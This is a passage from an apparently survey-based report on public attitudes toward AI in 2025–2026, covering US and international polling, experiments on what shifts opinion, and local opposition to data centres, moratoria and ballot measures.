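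The warnings may have made already worried people more worried without changing which side they were on. They may also have changed what people feared, but Quinnipiac's question about human survival can't be used to check this because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

People who are worried about AI mostly want companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% favoured slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Even that halt would be conditional, much like the moratorium on new reactors that most Americans approved after Three Mile Island. Eighty-six percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. Only 24% had at least some trust in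 the leaders of AI companies.

### How the parties changed places

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows the parties level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. A year later, Roser reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The national share stayed the same while the gap shifted from 15 points higher among Republicans to 7 points higher among Democrats.

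Fear of extinction has split along similar lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Nearly all of the increase was among people on the left, which would be surprising if everyone were simply reacting to the same improvements in AI.

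Who holds the presidency probably explains some of this. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2026, under President Trump, the shares were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Confidence in AI companies was about equal in the two parties in 2024, but it also fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears losing ground to China, and people may be taking their view of AI partly from the politicians they already support.

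The parties still differ less on AI than on many other issues. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 53% in the spring. But if hostility to AI becomes a mark of party loyalty, Republican concern could keep falling even as AI grows more capable.

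### Rising use and low salience

Americans have been using AI more while disliking it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024 (Pew changed the question slightly), and that 24% used one every day. Thirty percent of all adults, or about six in ten users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to do good.

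Frequent users of AI are less hostile to it than other people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, who were evenly split between optimists and pessimists. Using AI may reassure people, or people who like AI may just use it more. The pattern does not hold across age groups, since young adults use AI more than older adults and are also more hostile.

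Use may also have stopped growing for a time. The share of Annenberg's respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the spring and the summer, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. School holidays do not explain this well, because the share of non-users rose most among people over 65. This is weak evidence that people are refusing to use AI, because it comes from one survey over four months and people often use AI without realising it.

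In a March 2026 NBC News poll of registered voters, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, points out that this net rating of −20 was worse than the −18 for ICE, the federal immigration police. AI rated lower only because fewer voters had a positive view of it, since more had a negative view of ICE (56%). More than a quarter of voters were neutral about AI or had no opinion.

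Few voters treat AI as a priority. In a poll from late May and early June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely.

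"Don't care" may be too harsh, since some people probably say "likely" to a pollster without having thought much about it, and others may believe in the danger but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), worries about self-driving trucks taking his job but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

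Voters who do care have no obvious party to choose. In the late September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Jain's figures predate the September warnings, so AI may have become a higher priority since then. But they show that by the summer of 2026, a large share of Americans held very dark views of AI that did not decide their vote.

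## What makes people hostile to AI: experiments and differences between countries

Polls can show when Americans became more hostile to AI, but not why, because better chatbots, constant news about them and scientists' warnings all arrived within a few months. Researchers can separate some of these causes with an experiment that randomly assigns people to read a forecast or use a chatbot, since the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Comparisons between countries are cruder, but people in Seoul, Rome and Chicago can use nearly the same AI systems, so differences in their opinions of AI must come largely from something other than the technology.

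### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

If people become more hostile to AI as they come to believe it can do more, a forecast that it will replace workers in two years should alarm them more than a forecast that it will take decades. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

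According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found that these people were more concerned about technological unemployment than people who had read nothing, but wanted the same things from government. Those who had read a forecast also thought automation might come somewhat sooner, though not by enough to change their outlook much.

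UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible, but they did not ask participants about this. The result may also be partly due to chance. With about 610 people in each group, two groups with identical opinions could differ by 4 or 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. One forecast's effect can therefore be statistically significant while another's narrowly misses, even if their real effects are the same. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that nearer dates cause more worry, but much weaker reason to think that distant dates do.

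This is modest evidence against the timing claim. Many respondents may not have believed the date, and people who had been reading headlines about AI for 16 months may have learned little from one more forecast. People's reactions to reading about job loss also can't show how a legal clerk would react to being out of work.

Watching AI do their own job may affect people more than reading a date. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

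### What arguments can change

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They wrote three statements and attributed them to a fictitious politician. In one, the politician promised that automation and AI would bring new jobs and higher productivity. In another, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the third gave both sides. A control group read none of them.

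The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Menon and Zhang found that forecasts did not affect policy views, but they asked about specific policies, and on those the effects of the political statements were also less clear. Reading any of the three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Reading about job losses seems to make people want politicians to intervene without making them much surer which policies they want.

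The researchers also tested whether respondents would act, by offering them a choice of three real Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. About 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3%, or roughly 340 people, did. Of those who signed, 36% chose the pessimistic petition, so about 1% of the whole sample signed a petition against the effects of AI. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign, and the other two made them about 3 points less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain by campaigning on AI, which may help explain why voters with very pessimistic views of it have had no obvious party to vote for.

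A longer argument can change minds further, at least among people who come to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with a moderator who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the hour-long event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar permanent catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

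Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk on an audience that had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week. Information can also reduce people's concerns, as it did when Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs.

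### Half an hour with ChatGPT

The American polls do not show whether using AI makes people like it or people who like AI use it more. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) separated these explanations with a randomized experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took a median of 28 minutes.

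People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They were no more likely to expect to lose their job to a machine or to someone better with technology.

The researchers had expected the opposite, that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would fear for their jobs and turn against it. Most users found it useful, so they had not simply dismissed it as too weak to replace them. Yet the ChatGPT group was also more supportive of government training schemes and placed itself further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who would not. If so, a person can like AI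 more after using it and still want the government to do more about its effects.

This is the best evidence for the claim that hostility will pass, because the experience must have caused the improvement. But the researchers measured attitudes immediately after one session, when people had just had help with a tedious task. Over years of use, people also see what AI does to schoolwork, search results and hiring. Young Americans have had more of that experience than older Americans and have become more hostile since 2023. Most participants were beginners, and 23% said they never used ChatGPT, but the sample left out everyone without an account, so it was very unlikely to include people who refuse to use it on principle. The effect may also differ by sex. Men in the ChatGPT group were 10 points more likely than other men to see more benefits than drawbacks, while the difference for women was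 only about 1 point, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland during the period when ChatGPT appeared. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 others in July and August 2023. They asked both groups whether using AI was acceptable in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share wanting humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases.

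The timing makes ChatGPT an obvious suspect, but a before-and-after comparison counts everything that happened in between. The observed change is the sum of several effects:

change = effect of more capable AI + effect of more news about AI + effect of other events + differences between the two samples

The survey measures only the total change in acceptance, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. Swiss media coverage of AI roughly tripled, so frightening stories might have lowered acceptance even if ChatGPT had been much less capable. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar people who had encountered neither the chatbot nor news about it, and by 2023 no such group existed. Interviewing the same people twice would have removed the differences between samples, but not the other possible causes.

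The questions also covered much more than chatbots. The researchers told respondents that AI meant software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, and gave voice assistants and the systems behind self-driving cars as examples. A new chatbot did not make those systems any worse, but some people may have transferred their feelings about ChatGPT to everything else called AI, as Luccioni and LaCroix would expect.

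Much the same change happened in other countries. The market research company Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI internationally since 2022. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was again 52% in 2025, according to Ipsos figures collected in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The list of countries surveyed changed somewhat, but Pew's American surveys show a jump of similar size in the same year. In 2026 the share was 50%. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) observes that attitudes have moved little since that sudden shift, while the technology has kept changing fast.

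But nervousness about AI is not the same as hostility to it. Between 2022 and 2025, while more people worldwide became uneasy about AI, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain.

### Work and political anger

People who feel that AI threatens their work may turn against politicians and institutions as well as the technology. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and sorted workers by what they valued most in their job. A third valued the work itself most, 26% pay and benefits, 23% the company of others and 17% status.

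Workers who mainly wanted pay started with the most negative view of AI's political effects. But political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose more steeply with the perceived threat to jobs in their industry among workers who valued work for other reasons. The croppers of 1812 may have felt something similar, since the shearing frame threatened the standing of their skilled trade as well as their wages.

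The survey compared people at one time, so it can't show that the threat caused the anger. Someone who already thinks the system is rigged may expect employers to use AI against workers because of that belief. Jacobs notes a similar problem with another of his results. He works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, though it is not obvious that an AI company would gain from this finding.

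If the threat does cause the anger, money may not be enough to prevent it. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income 20% higher than their salary. Other researchers also think reactions to AI depend on who people expect it to help or harm. For *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked people in Great Britain separately about the risks and opportunities they expected from AI at work, because each might affect political attitudes differently. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that politicians' ability to exploit the issue will depend on who the public expects to win and lose.

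### The same systems in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how people in 25 countries answered Pew's question about concern and excitement in the first half of 2025. The pollsters interviewed people by telephone or face to face in most countries and used randomly recruited panels in Australia and the United States. This table shows 11 of the countries. Most of the people it leaves out were equally concerned and excited.

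| | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 45% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 22% |
| Greece | 47% | 10% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 41% |
| France | 35% | 15% | 52% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 53% |
| Israel | 21% | 29% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 14% |
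| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 21% |

In the median country, 34% of people were mainly concerned about AI. Concern was three times as common in the United States as in South Korea, although people in both countries could use the leading chatbots. The systems work better in some languages than in others, but worse performance in Korean could hardly explain a gap this large. Americans were also more worried about AI than the French or the Germans, even though Americans had accepted GM food when Europeans rejected it.

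People do not seem to worry more simply because they know more. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between the share who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned is only about 0.36. Within countries, the relationship is often reversed. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Young adults also tended to be more enthusiastic than older adults, most of all in Israel, where 46% of people under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Youth and heavy internet use therefore do not produce the hostility of young Americans in 2026 in every country.

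Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries online in March and April 2026 (Malay Mail, 2026). Unlike the Pew survey, Ipsos's survey included China.

| | China | Malaysia | 32-country average | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 70% | 55% | 44% | 38% |
| AI products make me excited | 83% | 70% | 51% | 38% | 33% |

British attitudes to AI are closer to those in the United States than to those in most of the world. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous and 29% excited.

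### Growth, trust, news and ownership

One explanation for these differences is that people welcome new technology where they associate it with getting richer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think this may be why people in China and India put less weight on safety than people elsewhere. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI regulations with randomly varied features and asked which one in each pair they preferred. Overall, people chose a regulation that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak to distinguish from chance in China.

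Economic growth as an explanation fits China, India and Malaysia well but doesn't fit elsewhere. Japan's economy has grown slowly for three decades, yet the Japanese are among the less worried in the Pew survey. Brazilians are much poorer than Germans and far more worried. People in a wealthy country might also stay optimistic because they remember how industry made it rich, as South Koreans can, but none of these surveys measured such memories.

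Trust in government is a better-supported explanation. In India 89% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, as did 72% in Israel, and both countries had little concern about AI. In Greece only 22% did, and concern was high. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting and 47% distrusting. Ipsos's surveys suggest the same. In the 2025 round, trust was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%. Within the European Union, Germans and the Dutch trusted the EU most to regulate AI, while the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles trusted it least. Concern was higher in those four countries than in Germany or the Netherlands, though France was only a point above the Netherlands.

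But trust may follow from enthusiasm. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI generally trusted their country more to regulate it. Trust also can't fully explain concern about AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, yet three months later the two parties were equally worried about it.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government had no clear effect on support for regulating AI. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, even though the Chinese are very optimistic about AI and Americans are pessimistic. Government policy has not closely matched public worry. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The United States has favoured innovation and left more to the market, even though more people are worried there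 than in most of Europe.

The effect of news coverage is harder to test, because none of these surveys recorded what people had read or watched. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, lists media and political narratives among the influences on opinion, along with trust in institutions and what AI is used for. People accept AI more readily when it helps a doctor with a diagnosis than when it is used to watch the public. The Chinese government controls the press and promotes AI, which may help to explain Chinese optimism. But American and British newspapers are both free to print alarming stories about AI, and Americans were still 11 points more worried than Britons in 2025. Over a quarter of the studies in the review concerned the United States and only about 8% concerned China, so there is less evidence about opinion in China, where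 people are more optimistic about AI.

A fourth possibility is that people resent AI when foreigners own it and profit from it. The United States doesn't fit this theory well, since it has most of the best-known AI companies and one of the most worried publics in the world. China also has leading AI companies, but its public is enthusiastic. Ownership may have more influence on the kind of rules people want. In five of the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

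### How far to trust the optimistic countries

Almost all the evidence of great enthusiasm for AI comes from online panels, which in poorer countries tend to miss older, rural and less educated people. Indonesia, for example, was among the most excited countries in Ipsos's 2025 survey. But in Pew's face-to-face survey, 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited, slightly below the median, and 32% were mainly concerned. The wording explains some of this difference, because Ipsos lets people say they are both excited and nervous, but the two surveys probably also reached different kinds of people.

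The same weakness affects the idea that people in these countries like AI because they use it more. The University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust in AI was also higher in those three countries. But Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated, and that across whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment cannot correct for every way in which panel members are unusual.

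Sampling alone cannot explain why Chinese respondents were more optimistic about AI than Americans. Even if the panel represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, the national share would be 42.5% (0.5 × 85%), above the American 38%. Some Chinese respondents may have given the answer they thought safe because their government promotes AI, and adjusting the sample cannot show how many did. But optimism about AI is not limited to authoritarian countries. In South Korea and Israel, which are both democracies, Pew found that more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about it.

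### Is capability enough?

AI's capability alone doesn't explain hostility toward it. Concern in 2025 ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, even though people in these countries had access to the same systems. Ipsos's measure of nervousness was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2023, despite large improvements in AI over that period.

AI's capability probably affected when people became more nervous about it. Nervousness rose in many countries at almost the same time, which suggests an international cause, and people would hardly have noticed ChatGPT if it could not hold a conversation. But ChatGPT was also free, easy to try and in the news every day. Later systems were far more capable, but they reached most people as updates to a product they already knew, and opinion moved much less. A sudden increase in AI's visibility to ordinary people therefore fits the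 evidence better than capability does, although the Swiss survey shows how hard it is to separate the two.

Something else must determine how many people in each country turn against AI once they have noticed it. Trust in government is the best-supported candidate, but the evidence is mostly correlations across a small number of countries. Experience of AI can improve opinions, at least for a few hours. None of the experiments involved real job losses, and no country had yet lost jobs to AI on a large scale when pollsters asked these questions, so nobody knows whether South Koreans would stay calm if their country did.

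## Data centres, protests and attacks, 2025–2026

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only about 1% of people signed a petition against the effects of AI. Americans have been much readier to act against data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They have packed council meetings, filed lawsuits, removed officials from office and voted for bans. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

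### Why data centres became the target

Data centre developers usually need local officials to rezone land or grant a permit, so opponents can attend hearings, challenge decisions in court and vote out the council. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* points out that even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays. People who dislike chatbots have no obvious way to stop one, because companies release new models everywhere at once and don't need a town's permission.

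Data centres can also make life worse for their neighbours, while most people who benefit from the computing live somewhere else. Common complaints are higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, developers cancelled at least 25 projects that year because of local opposition. Together these would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, an average of 188 megawatts each, which is roughly as much as 150,000 American homes use.

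Opposition was strongest at first where companies had built the most data centres. In spring 2025, 42 of the 142 activist groups that Data Center Watch had found were in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Data Center Watch predicted that other places would follow Virginia as construction spread. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reported hundreds of groups in 42 states by the end of the year, and its *Q1 2026* reported them in 49 by March 2026. The first count covered only 28 states, so part of the increase came from searching more widely. Still, the predicted backlash soon came, and the prediction relied on where companies were building rather than on what their models could do.

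### How the trackers count

Most of the totals in the news come from three trackers. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. Heatmap Pro is the research service of Heatmap, an energy and climate news site. Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, is a climate company.

Fortune (2026) attributes the widely quoted figure of 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025 to Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch. That figure includes projects that were only delayed. The same article reports more than 20 cancellations in early 2026, a quarterly record. The cancellation count probably comes from Heatmap Pro, because the article's totals for earlier years match Heatmap Pro's.

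Later figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) and Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
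| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | cancelled | 25 | not given |
| Heatmap Pro | 2026, to early October | cancelled | not given | over $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2025 | stopped | 7 | not given |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | stopped | 16 | not given |

McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted in the third quarter of 2026 at about $64 billion.

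These figures are not directly comparable. Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, yet its total for 2026 is higher than Data Center Watch's total for the first half of the year, which also includes delays. After searching public records and financial information, Heatmap Pro concluded that opposition had cost developers much more than anyone had thought. In Data Center Watch's figures, the number of disrupted projects fell after the first quarter of 2026. The average value of a disrupted project was about half what it had been in 2025.

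Data Center Watch calls a project blocked if officials refuse a permit or if the developer withdraws the proposal in response to local opposition. It calls a project delayed if the timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. If a company withdraws a project and then proposes a similar one nearby, it treats the two as separate, so the first still counts as blocked.

This rule made a large difference to its first report, which found $64 billion of disrupted projects over about two years. Blocked projects made up only $18 billion of that, including $14 billion for one project in Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Another company, DC Blox, returned to its site in Virginia with a smaller building. The other four blocked projects were worth about $3.3 billion,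 or 5% of the $64 billion. At least two of the "delayed" projects had already won approval from elected officials, though they still faced other hurdles.

But delays can also end a project. The largest delayed project in that report was the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court. In March 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld a ruling that the county's rezoning was invalid, and both developers gave up, according to the University of Florida. The county had spent over $1.7 million defending the project.

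The trackers also have to judge why a project stopped. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, because a developer may also lack electricity, customers or tax breaks. A company that has run out of money may say it stopped because residents objected.

### Festus, Missouri

Festus is a suburb of St. Louis with about 12,000 people. In early 2026 CRG, a subsidiary of the construction company Clayco, wanted to build a $6 billion data centre there on about 360 acres of woodland. CRG had not named the company that would operate the centre. In early March, Mayor Sam Richards told a local radio station that the project's opponents were a vocal minority, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*.

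On 30 March the city council voted 6–2 to approve the plan. Particle.news' *Festus Voters Oust Four Council Members Over $6 Billion AI Data Center* reports that the next day residents packed a meeting to protest against what they called a rushed and opaque process. They feared higher electricity bills, a huge industrial site next to their homes, and the city forcing people to sell their land.

The city held its council elections on 7 April, eight days after the vote. Four of the eight members, all supporters of the plan, were standing for re-election, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Backlash Over $6B Data Center Flips Festus City Council* (2026). All four lost, and none got more than 35% of the vote. Residents turned out "in droves", according to Tomich's *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* (2026). The mayor was wrong, at least about the people who voted.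 The timing helped the opponents, because residents were still angry about the council's decision when the election came.

Of the four council members who remained, two had voted for the data centre and two against, so the council would be 6–2 against it if all four newcomers were opposed. But the election did not cancel the agreement the previous council had approved, so opponents went to court to have it and the rezoning declared void. According to Particle.news' *Festus Voters Oust Four Council Members Over $6 Billion Data Center Deal*, they alleged secret talks with the developer, too little public notice, open-records violations and illegal "spot zoning", which means rezoning one property to benefit its owner. They also started petitions to remove the remaining officials.

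Voters in Independence, near Kansas City, removed two council members that same week. In March the council had given more than $6 billion in tax breaks to Nebius, the company behind a planned data centre. Misty Vaughn, who helped lead the opposition, told KBIA (2026) that the data centre had become "a symbol of a much larger frustration about transparency". Her Facebook group had more than 117,000 members, nearly the population of Independence, so many of them probably lived elsewhere.

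Voters have sometimes stopped a project. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, they recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled a $100 million data centre the following month. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later.

### Moratoria

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, in 14 states in total. Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 2027, but it fell one House vote short of taking effect, according to Data Center Watch. New York then became the first state with a moratorium, pausing very large new data centres for one year. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on connecting data centres to the grid while the state audited planned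 projects.

Some local governments have acted before any developer applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives these examples, among others:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while officials write land-use and environmental rules.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring city in Minnesota.
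- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers had approached neighbouring towns.
- Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a data centre there.

Most of the moratoriums on data centres were temporary, and councils often used the time to write rules on noise, water and distance from houses. Officials who passed one did not always want to keep data centres out. A county in Kentucky, however, banned them permanently.

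Governments in other countries had paused new data centres before those in the United States did. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019, and Amsterdam paused them the same year. Both acted before ChatGPT existed, because they were worried about how much electricity and land data centres used.

### The October poll and the November elections

In October 2026 ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked a randomly recruited panel of Americans about AI and data centres. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good.

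Opposition seems to have grown quickly. In spring 2025 Data Center Watch cited a survey in which most Americans supported building data centres in general, though most were sceptical of projects in their own communities. Heatmap Pro's surveys found the public about evenly divided over a data centre near their home. Nine months later a majority were strongly opposed, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*.

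On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive side in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres.

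Opponents won 40 of 41 measures in places where data centres were already in dispute, so the results do not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. Two-thirds of the measures were in Ohio and Illinois. Some were only advisory, and the total depends on what one includes. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45. But opposition in Ohio extended beyond the towns that voted. In a Bowling Green State University poll that October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

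Data centres were also prominent in campaigns for higher office. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats spent over three times as much as Republicans. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. Of the 34 governors whose victories the Associated Press had confirmed, 32 supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoria, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

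It is much less clear that data centres decided any of these races. They were not among the top issues for most voters, and Democrats were winning in many places for other reasons. Clayton Tucker, Texas's new agriculture commissioner, said his promise to fight data centres was critical to his victory, but winning candidates often credit their favourite issue. In September Data Center Watch had found "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centres consistently determined who won.

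The issue may have had more influence on what candidates promised. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, had opposed any moratorium but later supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Many Democrats also linked data centres to electricity prices, so a voter mainly concerned about the cost of living could oppose the centres without ranking AI as an important issue.

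### Is it the AI or the building?

Egan, writing for the market research company Industrial Info Resources, argues that communities oppose data centres over land use, water, noise, lights and electricity prices. People have objected to wind farms, fracking and power lines on the same grounds. On this view, AI is incidental to the opposition.

The complaints in Festus fit this reading well, and so does earlier opposition to data centres. In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, planners in Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely deferred a decision on a data centre after pressure from neighbours. Party politics fits too. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society. But in a Data Center Watch review of politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55% were Republicans. Many of the projects were in Republican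 areas, where officials had to deal with them whatever they thought of AI.

The poll also shows that some people oppose data centres without being hostile to AI. About 66% of Americans opposed new data centres and 43% did not say that AI was bad for society. These figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% were in both groups. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply between spring and summer 2026 among people whose expectations of AI had hardly changed.

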